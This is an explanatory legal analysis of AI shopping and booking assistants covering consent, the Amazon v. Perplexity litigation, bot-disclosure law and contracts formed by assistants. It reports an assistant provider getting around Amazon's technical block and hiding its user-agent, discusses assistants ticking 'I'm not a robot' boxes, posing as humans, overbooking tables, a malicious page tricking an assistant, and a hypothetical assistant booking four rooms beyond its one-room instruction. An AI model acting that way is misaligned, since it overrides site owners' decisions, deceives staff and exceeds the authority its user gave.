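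The case for going further is that people often consent without much thought. Nobody can read every policy, and many banners are designed to get people to accept. An assistant that consistently applies a person's considered wishes may respect those wishes more than the person's own hurried click does. For example, an instruction to accept anonymous visitor statistics from news sites and nothing else is arguably more specific than most clicks on "accept all". People can also authorise a human representative to agree to things for them.

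Treating refusals separately from acceptances resolves much of this disagreement. Under the GDPR, silence is not consent, so an assistant does not need authority to consent for Ana when it declines optional tracking. It could decline by default without asking her. Only acceptances require her decision, and any consent to the use of her health data should come directly from her. Ana would then have to answer far fewer questions than there are banners, though some sites may not work or may charge a fee when the assistant declines.

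Delegation has its own risks. The model may misread a policy, and Freiberger leaves open who would then be responsible. A provider that earns money from advertising would have a reason to make its assistant consent too readily. The profile is also sensitive because it describes what a person worries about and which sites they visit. Freiberger therefore wants it to stay on the user's device and to contain general patterns instead of a detailed history. An assistant that runs on the provider's computers doesn't meet the first condition.

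### Withdrawing consent

The GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier uses unlawful, but the organisation must stop relying on the consent from then on. If Ana tells her assistant to forget her illness, the provider may delete the note that names it. But the assistant may also have saved a list of restaurants it chose because of the illness, and that list may not mention coeliac disease. Other copies may remain in the log, the confirmation email, the restaurant's reservation system and the hotel's breakfast list.

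Each organisation may also have a different legal basis for processing the data. The hotel can keep an invoice that tax law requires it to keep, even if Ana withdraws her consent, but it would have little reason to keep her breakfast request. When a controller erases data at a person's request, it must normally inform anyone it shared the data with, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and it can do so only if it knows who they are. Inside Global Tech reports the British regulator's concern that companies may struggle to find and correct personal data across the connected parts of these systems.

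In its advertising report, the ICO expects greater automation to help companies pass on people's choices, including withdrawals, to everyone in the supply chain. An assistant that sent Ana's dietary request to four businesses could notify all four of a withdrawal in a few seconds. To do so, it needs a record of its disclosures, but Jenkins and colleagues warn that the logs that make a system accountable can become a form of surveillance. They suggest keeping routine data for less time than evidence of incidents and restricting who can see each part. A record for handling withdrawals could list only the recipient, the date and the kind of information, such as "dietary request", without naming the illness.

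## Entering websites and saying that an assistant is acting

Ana can decide what her assistant reads and whom it tells, but the websites it visits belong to other people, and some of them prohibit AI assistants. American courts have begun to decide whether an assistant may enter a website that prohibits it if the user has let it use her account. The dispute is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop.

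### Amazon v. Perplexity

The dispute started with an older product, Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" tool. Retail Insight Network reports that, according to Amazon's court filing, the tool placed orders in November 2024 through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon says it noticed Comet in August 2025. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* relays Amazon's account that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it. Amazon says it complained twice to Perplexity's chief executive in September. It sued on 4 November.

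Much of the dispute was about the user-agent string, a short text that a browser sends to identify its software to a website. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal when the assistant was active. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) notes that such a string would have allowed Amazon to block the assistant. In its complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon called this trespass by "code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

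Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. To win, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond what was authorised, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon made a similar claim under Californian law. On 9 March 2026 a federal district judge, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. She considered it a close question, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). But she found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg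 Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a report carried by Stockopedia. The court eventually relied more on how the software works than on analogies. When a user asks for an item, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, but only the browser exchanges data with Amazon.

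On 4 August the three appeal judges set the order aside. They followed an earlier Supreme Court decision, *Van Buren v. United States*, and treated access as entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity's servers never enter Amazon's. The Act punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the judges considered the assistant a tool, however advanced, so the user is the one who enters. The Californian claim failed for the same reason, although that state's law defines access more broadly.

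The Act also creates crimes, so the judges resolved any ambiguity against liability. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

The hardest precedent for Perplexity was the Ninth Circuit's 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power brought people's social media accounts together in one place, and the court held it liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. The judges in the Amazon case distinguished that decision on two grounds. First, the 2016 court had mostly discussed whether Power was authorised and, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, had assumed without much analysis that Power had accessed Facebook's servers. Second, Power's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook without going through a user's computer. Comet's assistant was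 more like the browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), which collected data that Meta had already sent to its users. The assistant does more than collect data, but neither Perplexity's servers nor BrandTotal's had direct contact with the website involved.

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. They considered the risk of the assistant missing the best price to be abstract, and they expected disappointed shoppers to blame the assistant they had chosen. On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing before a larger group of judges. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

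### What the ruling leaves open

The ruling concerns a temporary order, so the judges estimated who was likely to win and did not finally decide whether assistants may enter websites. The case continues in the district court. The judges left open claims in contract and tort (civil wrongs such as trespass). HaystackID points out that they also did not consider a separate fraud provision of the Act.

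A court might also rule differently on an assistant with a different design. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, another law firm's analysis, warns that assistants that do not use the user's computer as a relay carry more risk. OpenAI's dots are one example, since their browser runs on OpenAI's computers. If Ana sent a dot to a shop that prohibits assistants, OpenAI's computers would contact the shop's directly, much as Power's systems did with Facebook. Ana would give the same instruction and get the same result with either design, so it is odd for the law to depend on where the browser runs.

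A court could still decide that the user is the one who enters the website. Commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls the *Cablevision* copyright case. The company ran a video recorder as a service, and the court held that the customers who pressed the button had made the recordings. Applying that reasoning to a dot would protect OpenAI. But Goldman also expects courts to look closely at how much the provider does, and nobody yet knows how much it can do before it loses that protection.

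Websites will most likely rely on contract law to control assistants' access. In a footnote, the judges said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray cite the case of hiQ, a data company that copied public LinkedIn profiles and won in the Ninth Circuit under the same Act. The district court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

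This moves some of the legal risk to users. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that Amazon's conditions on agents are addressed to customers who use or allow one, not to companies like Perplexity. If the customer is the one who enters the site, any breach of those conditions is hers. A shop has little to gain from suing Ana over an order and is more likely to close her account. She could then lose her stored credit, her subscriptions and the ability to return what she has bought. She may not know about this risk, whereas the assistant's provider knows which large sites object. When a site prohibits assistants, the assistant should therefore stop and tell her, even if it could continue.

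Amazon has since used both its contract terms and technical blocks against assistants. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers showed to be false. The August ruling rests on the finding that those servers never contact Amazon's, so new evidence on that point could reopen the question of access. On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Muse users saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

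### Should a website be able to refuse?

Amazon argues that apps buying from other businesses should identify themselves and accept those businesses' decisions about whether to take part. It compares assistants to food delivery apps, which need restaurants' cooperation. It also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that passwords and payment details are kept in secure storage, where the assistant cannot see them.

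Perplexity argues that an assistant has the same permissions as its user, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. In its appeal brief, it accused Amazon of protecting its own business, saying Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertising (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). The Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned in their own brief that Amazon's interpretation of the hacking laws would discourage journalists and researchers who collect information with automated tools (Knight Institute, 2026, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*).

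The comparison with delivery apps is only partly right, because a delivery app advertises a restaurant's food to the public, while Comet's assistant works inside the account of an existing Amazon customer. It is more like a friend whom Ana sends to the shop with her list, except that it sends pictures of her account page to another company. Amazon has a legitimate interest in how that company protects them. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised recommendations, but that is a much weaker reason for a ban, since Ana may be using an assistant to avoid being influenced by them.

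Perplexity's argument goes too far in the other direction. Ana's permission cannot oblige a small hotel to handle thousands of automated searches a day. A better compromise would let websites set conditions on what assistants do, such as how many pages they request and how they store passwords, but would not let websites exclude assistants for comparing prices. This would be difficult to enforce because, as Goldman says of website operators generally, they need the power to keep out attackers but will claim more power than they need.

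### Tickets and restaurant tables

Websites have a stronger case for excluding software when what they sell is scarce. In 2007 Ticketmaster won a case against RMG. Ticket brokers had used RMG's software to buy scarce seats before other people could. Goldman asks whether, under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Ticketmaster would now have a claim only against the brokers.

Congress later passed a law specifically for tickets, the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016. It prohibits bypassing security measures that ticket issuers use to enforce their posted purchase limits or the order in which people buy. It also prohibits selling tickets obtained this way if the seller took part in the bypassing or should have known about it. The Act covers public events, such as concerts and matches, at venues that hold more than 200 people. The Federal Trade Commission and the states enforce it. The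 Commission brought its first cases in 2021, against three New York ticket brokers.

Suppose Ana asks her assistant for four concert tickets. The Act doesn't prohibit the assistant from waiting in the online queue and buying within the ticket limit. But if it defeats a test designed to keep software from jumping the queue, it may break the law even for one ticket, because the ban on circumvention does not depend on the number of tickets or on resale. The Act doesn't settle whether Ana or the provider would be responsible. A regulator would have little reason to pursue Ana over a single seat, but more reason to pursue a provider whose assistant did this for a million users.

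The BOTS Act does not cover restaurants. People had been using software to book tables at popular restaurants and then selling the reservations, and tables could stay empty when the reservations didn't sell. New York responded in December 2024 with the Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, which took effect in February 2025. It prohibits third-party reservation services from listing, advertising, promoting or selling a restaurant's reservations without a written agreement with the restaurant.

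An assistant that reserves one free table in Ana's name probably falls outside this prohibition, because it makes a reservation for a diner rather than listing or selling one. The provider might still count as a reservation service, since the law's definition includes internet services that arrange reservations for customers. It would be in a much weaker position if it charged for each table, or advertised access to particular restaurants without their agreement. The duty falls on the service, so Ana would not break this law by eating at the restaurant.

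Neither law prevents an assistant from reserving more tables than its user needs. To keep Ana's options open, an assistant might reserve three tables and cancel two of them an hour before dinner. Each reservation is free and in her real name, but the restaurant loses business by turning away diners it could have served. The problem grows when many assistants compete for the same tables.

### Telling people that they are dealing with a machine

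Some restaurants take reservations only by telephone, so the assistant has to speak to a person. In the recorded calls that Google played when it demonstrated Duplex in May 2018, the software said "um" and "mm-hmm" like a human caller, and the staff did not seem to realise that it was a machine. The audience applauded, but the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration horrifying because the hesitations seemed designed to deceive the person answering. Within days Google promised that Duplex would identify itself. In demonstrations for journalists that June, it introduced itself as Google's automated booking service and said that it was recording the call.

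California passed a law on bots later that year, and it has applied since July 2019. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses that they are using a bot is not liable. The law applies only online, so it does not cover telephone calls like Duplex's. An assistant that emails a hotel a question without saying it is an AI would probably not violate the law either, because nobody intends to deceive the hotel about anything else. The law would be more relevant to an assistant that pretends to be a student with little money while negotiating with a private seller on Facebook Marketplace.

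The European rule is much broader. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. The rule makes an exception where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, and it doesn't require proof of an intention to deceive. Its wording is not limited to the system's own user, so it should also protect the restaurant employee who answers a call from Ana's assistant. The provider, not Ana, is responsible for complying.

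Article 50 does not require an assistant to identify itself to a website when it fills in a form that only software processes. Emails are less clear. If Ana's assistant corresponds with the hotel by itself, the clerk is interacting with an AI system. If it only drafts a message that Ana reads and sends, the clerk is arguably dealing with Ana. (European model rules on contracts made by assistants also address disclosure.)

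### The case for disclosure and the case for silence

The main reason for disclosure is honesty. The restaurant employee may speak differently to a machine, object to being recorded, or decide not to spend five minutes answering its questions. An assistant that hides what it is denies her these choices. Disclosure also helps control fraud. An unidentified program that signs in to Ana's account and orders a television looks much like a thief with her password, and the shop may freeze the account. If the shop knows that customers use assistants, it can apply suitable checks to such orders and trace what happened when one goes wrong.

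The argument against disclosure is that it can hurt the user. By November 2025, Amazon had blocked "ChatGPT-User", the name ChatGPT uses when it fetches live information (Modern Retail, 2025). An assistant that identified itself was easier to block than one that looked like an ordinary browser. People may also react badly. In a field experiment on sales calls, telling customers at the start that the caller was a chatbot reduced purchases by almost 80% (Luo et al., 2019). A restaurant taking a booking has more reason to stay on the line than someone receiving a sales call, but some employees would surely hang up.

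A seller could also charge assistants more. If a hotel knows that an assistant tends to accept the first room under its user's limit, the hotel can show that assistant a higher price. This is a good reason to keep Ana's $300 limit secret, but a weaker reason to hide that she is using an assistant. Human agents routinely say that they are calling for a client without revealing the client's budget.

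An assistant has the weakest case for not identifying itself when it is dealing with a person. Ana's interest in getting a table does not entitle her assistant to deceive the employee who answers the phone, and it can avoid doing so with one sentence at the start of the call. On the web, an assistant that visits a public page without announcing itself misleads hardly anyone, but one that ticks a box marked "I'm not a robot" makes a false statement. An assistant that disguises itself after the site's owner has told it to leave is knowingly evading the owner's decision.

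Lawmakers who require assistants to identify themselves to websites should also ensure fair treatment by limiting the reasons a dominant shop may refuse an assistant or charge its user more. Without such limits, a disclosure requirement would make it easier for the shop to shut out every assistant but its own. At present, an honest provider risks losing access to the largest shops, while a competitor that disguises its assistant may get in. Requiring disclosure would remove that advantage only if regulators could detect the disguise, which is one purpose of cryptographic identification.

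## When a contract made by an assistant binds the user

Suppose Ana's assistant finds a hotel whose website accepts assistants, and books four non-refundable rooms instead of one for a two-night stay. It counted four people in the email thread and concluded that each of them needed a room. At $289 a night, one room would have cost $578. The hotel charges Ana's saved card $2,312, and she learns about the other three rooms from the confirmation email.

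The hotel will say it has a contract with Ana for all four. A contract requires agreement, which usually means one side makes an offer and the other accepts it. But Ana never saw the hotel's offer, and probably nobody at the hotel saw the acceptance, because its software handled the booking. Whether the contract binds her depends first on attribution, the legal rule that treats what a machine did as the act of a particular person.

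Courts dealt with contracts made in a party's absence long before AI assistants. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a judgment about contracts between trading programs, draws on two English cases. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), Lord Denning explained that the owner of an automatic ticket machine makes an offer by presenting it as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by paying. In a 2007 case, insurers had given their criteria to a program that quoted prices and issued policies. The court held that a policy could bind an insurer that did not yet know about it, because the insurer had agreed in advance to accept what the software produced.

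This reasoning easily covers Ana if her assistant books the one room she wanted. The outcome is less clear if the assistant goes beyond her instructions.

### Tool, agent or legal person

The law could treat the assistant as Ana's tool, which would make the booking hers just as if she had filled in the form. It could treat the assistant like a human agent, who binds her only when acting within the authority she has given or appears to have given. Or it could treat the assistant as a legal person, like a company, which makes contracts in its own name and is liable for them.

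Giving assistants legal personality would solve little. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots, but the EU never created one. An assistant has no money, so a hotel that sued it would collect nothing unless somebody had to fund or insure the assistant. That would probably be the provider, whom the law could make liable directly. A separate legal status could also help companies avoid responsibility for their own software.

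The airline Air Canada made a similar argument. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but it linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

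In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

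Moffatt won because Air Canada had carelessly given false information that Moffatt reasonably relied on. Rivers did not have to decide whether a chatbot can make a contract, and the decision does not bind other courts. Air Canada could also test and correct its own software, whereas Ana can do little to test or correct an assistant that its provider built. The case is therefore good evidence that courts will not treat software as a separate person, but weaker evidence that consumers should be responsible for their assistants in the way companies are.

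Agency law is a closer fit. Stern and Greenwood explain in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that under American law an assistant cannot be a legal agent because it is not a legal entity, but the company operating it might be an agent. A human agent can bind the person they act for, called the principal, through actual or apparent authority. Actual authority comes from what the principal told the agent to do. Apparent authority comes from what an outsider reasonably believes the agent may do, based on the principal's behavior.

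Ana gave the assistant actual authority to book one room at most. But she let it use her account and saved card, so the hotel could reasonably believe that she had approved the booking. An instruction that the hotel could not see would not change this. She could also ratify the booking (accept it afterwards), for example by offering the spare rooms to her friends.

Under the agency approach, unlike the tool approach, Ana can argue that she is not bound because the assistant had neither kind of authority. When a human agent acts without authority, the seller can usually claim against the agent. A seller cannot claim against software, so it would need a claim against the provider. If a court treated the provider as Ana's agent, the provider would also owe her a duty of loyalty. Stern and Greenwood found that some providers' terms accept an agency relationship, but they expect other providers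 to prefer independent contractor status.

Current law mostly treats the assistant as a tool. This is simple for sellers, who do not have to investigate what each customer told their software. It also requires no new legal status and puts the risk on the person who chose to use the software and benefits from it. These reasons for the rule are weaker when the user, instead of controlling the tool, can only describe a goal and hope that the assistant interprets it correctly.

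### The American statutes

The main American law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Despite the name, the drafters wrote in their official comments that such a program is a tool and that whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results.

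Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The drafters found the necessary intention in the programming and use of the machine. Section 9 attributes an electronic record, such as an order, to a person if it was that person's act. The comments extend this to the acts of the person's electronic agent, such as a computer that orders new stock when the inventory meets preset conditions.

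Ana's assistant is much less predictable than that computer. The drafters assumed that electronic agents would stay within their programming, but they foresaw programs that learn from experience and might act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They left the courts to adapt the definition.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 contains a similar rule, which also applies in New York. Under section 101(h), a court may not refuse to recognise a contract only because electronic agents helped to form it, as long as their action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Other law determines when an agent's action is attributable to that person.

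Under these rules, the hotel has a strong argument that Ana has booked four rooms. Her best hope is section 10 of the uniform act, which lets an individual escape the effect of a mistake made while dealing with another person's electronic agent if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly report the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning anything received, and not have benefited from it. A seller cannot exclude this right in its terms.

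Suppose Ana had booked the hotel herself and typed 4 rooms instead of 1. If the website had charged her card immediately, she could have cancelled under section 10. If it had first shown her a page with "4 rooms, $2,312" and a button to confirm, she could not have cancelled, because the page would have given her a chance to notice the mistake. The rule encourages sellers to add a confirmation page.

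Section 10 protects Ana much less when her assistant makes the mistake. The drafters' comments limit the right to reverse a transaction to human errors and leave errors by an electronic agent to other rules. In a later part of their series, Stern and Greenwood interpret the section more generously. They write that customers can reverse a transaction if the assistant gave them no means of preventing or correcting the error. They sensibly advise providers to let users review a purchase before it is final. But their interpretation is hard to reconcile with the comments, and it would make the hotel lose a contract because another company's software lacked a review step.

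Section 10 has another rule for parties that have agreed on a procedure for catching errors. If Ana and the hotel had agreed that the hotel would text her a code before accepting a booking for more than two rooms, and the hotel didn't send one, she could cancel. Without such an agreement, the ordinary law of mistake applies.

As Stern and Greenwood summarise that law, Ana would have to show that the mistake concerned a basic assumption behind the contract, that it had a material effect that harmed her, and that she did not bear the risk of it. She would also have to show either that the hotel knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable (extremely unfair). They give the example of an assistant that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer attending a conference in Paris, Texas. The French hotel might have reason to know of the mistake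 if the booking mentioned the conference in Texas.

A booking of four rooms for four adults would not alert Ana's hotel to a mistake. Paying an extra $1,734 would be painful but probably not unconscionable, since she would be paying the normal price for the rooms. The hotel could also argue that people who use assistants accept the risk of being misunderstood. Ana would probably lose under American law, unless the hotel agreed to release her.

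### Whose knowledge counts when software makes the contract

Under the law of mistake, a court has to consider what the other side knew, which is difficult when the other side was also a program. The Singapore court faced this problem in *Quoine*. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which a firm called B2C2 traded using its own software. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed most of the orders on the exchange, so the program lost access to outside prices. The exchange's software then flagged two customers who had borrowed the currency ether as possibly unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

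That price came from B2C2's software. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoins per ether so that the program could keep running when it found too few orders to work from. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoins. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it.

The court held that the programs had made valid contracts, although none of the people involved knew about them in advance. Quoine argued that the contracts failed because the two customers had made a mistake and B2C2 had taken advantage of it. Since a program has no knowledge of its own, the court considered what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the contract was formed. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the price,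 and whether he meant to exploit this.

The majority found that he had not, and that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contracts. The judges divided four to one. Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) confirms that the majority upheld Quoine's liability for reversing the trades. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have considered how a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have viewed them. Anyone seeing a price 250 times the market rate would have suspected a serious error.

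The majority's approach would not help Ana. Whoever programmed the hotel's website had no reason to think that anyone booking four rooms must be mistaken. Even a note from her assistant, "one room for Ana", might make no difference if only software received it before the contract was formed. A human clerk who read the note would have known something was wrong. The approach can therefore leave a seller that automates its bookings better off than one that employs people to read them. Mance's approach would reduce this advantage.

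The problem is harder when the hotel makes the mistake. Suppose it lists a $289 room at $2.89, and Ana's assistant books it. Ana would have known the price was wrong if she had seen it, but she didn't, and the provider's engineers have never heard of this hotel. The court in *Quoine* limited its analysis to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. A language model can respond differently to the same page, and nobody programmed its response to this price. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* calls the question of whose mental state then matters "the Knowledge Issue".

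One answer would be to ask what Ana would have known if she had seen the information her assistant received. Users then couldn't profit from obvious errors just because they hadn't looked at the screen. The same test should apply to the hotel, which would be responsible if its software ignored a clear warning.

### The United Nations model law

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 as a template for national laws. It covers systems whose output is not fully predictable. Under Article 5, a contract cannot be invalid only because no person reviewed the system's actions.

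Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated action, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected result is not enough to deny attribution. UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) lists facts that may help identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its operation and who benefited. The provider runs Ana's assistant and controls much of how it works, but she is using it to book a room, so the booking is probably attributable to her. Article 7 does not displace agency law, and other rules govern any claim Ana has against the provider.

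The agreed procedure could cause trouble for consumers. A booking site's terms might make anything done through Ana's account binding on her. If her assistant accepts those terms, it has agreed for her that its own actions bind her. The model law does not override consumer protection law, so a court could still refuse to apply an unfair term.

Attribution does not settle whether Ana must pay. Article 8, which countries may leave out, limits when the other party can rely on an unexpected action. Two conditions must both be met:

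- the party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action, and
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it.

Ana might meet the condition about her expectations, since she asked for one room. But the hotel would reply that assistants often make mistakes, and that this one had read an email thread about four people. As assistants' mistakes become better known, users will find it harder to call any mistake unexpected. Ana would almost certainly fail the condition about the hotel's knowledge, because the booking looked normal. She would have a much better case if the assistant had booked 40 rooms in the name of one guest.

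According to UNCITRAL's guide, Article 8 covers programming errors, transmission errors and interference by third parties as well as misjudgments by the AI model. It could therefore apply if a malicious web page had tricked the assistant into booking the extra rooms. Ana would still have to show that the hotel knew or should have known, which would be easy only if the hotel had written the page.

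Countries disagreed about whether to have a special rule for unexpected results. Some thought that existing law could handle them and that a special rule might interfere with that law, while others found the rule useful. They compromised by making it optional. The parties to a contract can also agree to exclude the rule, so a seller's terms might remove the protection unless consumer law prevents this.

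### The European model rules

The European Law Institute, an independent organisation that drafts proposals for legal reform, wrote rules for consumers who use assistants. Its members adopted them in April 2025, according to the institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The rules cover both the contract through which a consumer obtains an assistant and the contracts the consumer then makes with the assistant's help. The institute calls the assistant's provider the supplier.

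The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), a report on a public discussion held that June, describes the main provisions. Article 6 requires suppliers to use the confirmation model or the objection model described earlier, or to let consumers opt out entirely. Either model would have given Ana a chance to stop the four-room booking.

Articles 12 and 15 deal with conflicts of interest and require suppliers to warn users when they learn of a problematic trading partner. For example, if the supplier knew that a hotel regularly refused to honour bookings, it would have to tell Ana. Conflicts of interest could matter here too, since a supplier that earns a commission on every room gains from booking four.

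Article 22 matters most for the four rooms because it limits how far an assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. Under UNCITRAL's Article 7, an unexpected action is still attributed to the user, who can escape its effects only through other rules. Ana could argue that nobody who asks for "a hotel room" expects four. The hotel could answer that a room for each adult is an ordinary interpretation of a trip for four friends. Ana's argument seems better, because she used the singular and the cost was four times as high, but a judge could disagree.

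Her argument would be much weaker if she had confirmed the booking. A confirmation screen protects a user who reads it, but if the user confirms without reading, the hotel can use that confirmation as evidence against them.

### Objections to the European rules

At the webinar, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned whether the institute's approach differs from agency law. The rules call assistants tools but give them features like those of agents. Article 22 supports this point, because a tool's user is normally responsible for whatever it does, whereas an agent can bind the person it represents only within limits. Still, Tang thought the new approach could help bring different legal traditions together.

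Tang also worried about unfairness to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. The hotel received an order that looked valid, set aside four rooms and may have turned other guests away. If the booking does not bind Ana, the hotel could be left with three empty rooms because of software it did not choose or control. This unfairness is the strongest argument for a rule like UNCITRAL's Article 8, under which the seller loses only if it knew or should have known that something was wrong.

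The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* partly answers this objection, because it also covers suppliers' liability to third parties. A hotel that loses a booking because an assistant malfunctioned might therefore have a claim against the supplier. That would be fairer than leaving the loss with the hotel, provided the claim is quick and cheap enough to be worth making for three rooms.

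This answer leads to the other main objection, that the rules burden suppliers. Tang suggested that some of the liability provisions might discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, praised the institute's contribution to legal certainty but warned that overly rigid obligations could also discourage innovation.

In the discussion that followed, participants considered insurance and the idea that suppliers are best able to avoid these risks. A supplier sees mistakes across many users and can correct the software, while Ana and the hotel see only one booking. Marie Jull Sørensen, one of the drafters, emphasised transparency, accountability and strong protection for consumers.

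The size of the burden depends on how often assistants make expensive mistakes. Suppose each mistake costs $1,734, like Ana's. If one booking in 10,000 goes wrong, a supplier could cover the losses with about 17 cents per booking, which it could easily absorb or add to its price. If one in 100 does, it would need more than $17 per booking, which might make cheap bookings unprofitable. Liability would then mainly discourage suppliers whose assistants are not yet reliable enough to book without asking, which seems reasonable.

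The UNCITRAL text and the European rules are non-binding models that legislators may adopt, change or ignore. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) expect legislation to take time. Their *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* proposes terms that businesses could use immediately, but it is a working draft that the European Law Institute has not approved.

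The draft offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome", and the result in Ana's case depends on which one applies. If the term means an action outside the limits in the contract with the seller, a booking of four rooms would qualify only if that contract set a lower maximum. If it means something the parties could not reasonably expect, the result is uncertain. If it means a departure from the user's own settings, a setting of "one room" would be enough. The last definition is the best for Ana, but it would expose the hotel to a risk that depends on settings it cannot see.

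The draft covers only contracts between businesses. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* describes a wider project, running until March 2027, that is also meant to produce terms for consumers. The consumer terms will have to comply with the rules against unfair terms.

### Undoing a reservation

Consumer law may release Ana from a contract even if the booking would otherwise bind her. In Britain, an online seller must clearly state the main features and total price just before the customer orders, and the customer must explicitly acknowledge the obligation to pay. *AI shopping agents*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, points out that these rules assume a person is reviewing the order. How they apply to an assistant that buys alone is uncertain and untested.

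CMS suggests that it may be enough for the seller to give the information to the assistant. That would be fair to sellers, who may not know they are dealing with software. But the hotel would then fulfil its duty by clearly stating "4 rooms, $2,312" to the assistant, even though Ana never sees it. The provider might still be liable for misleading her, and CMS warns that the provider's terms could not exclude all liability.

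The right of withdrawal is simpler because it doesn't depend on who made a mistake. The European Union's *Consumer Rights Directive* generally lets consumers withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. If Ana's assistant bought four suitcases instead of one, she could normally send back three, but she might have to pay for the return.

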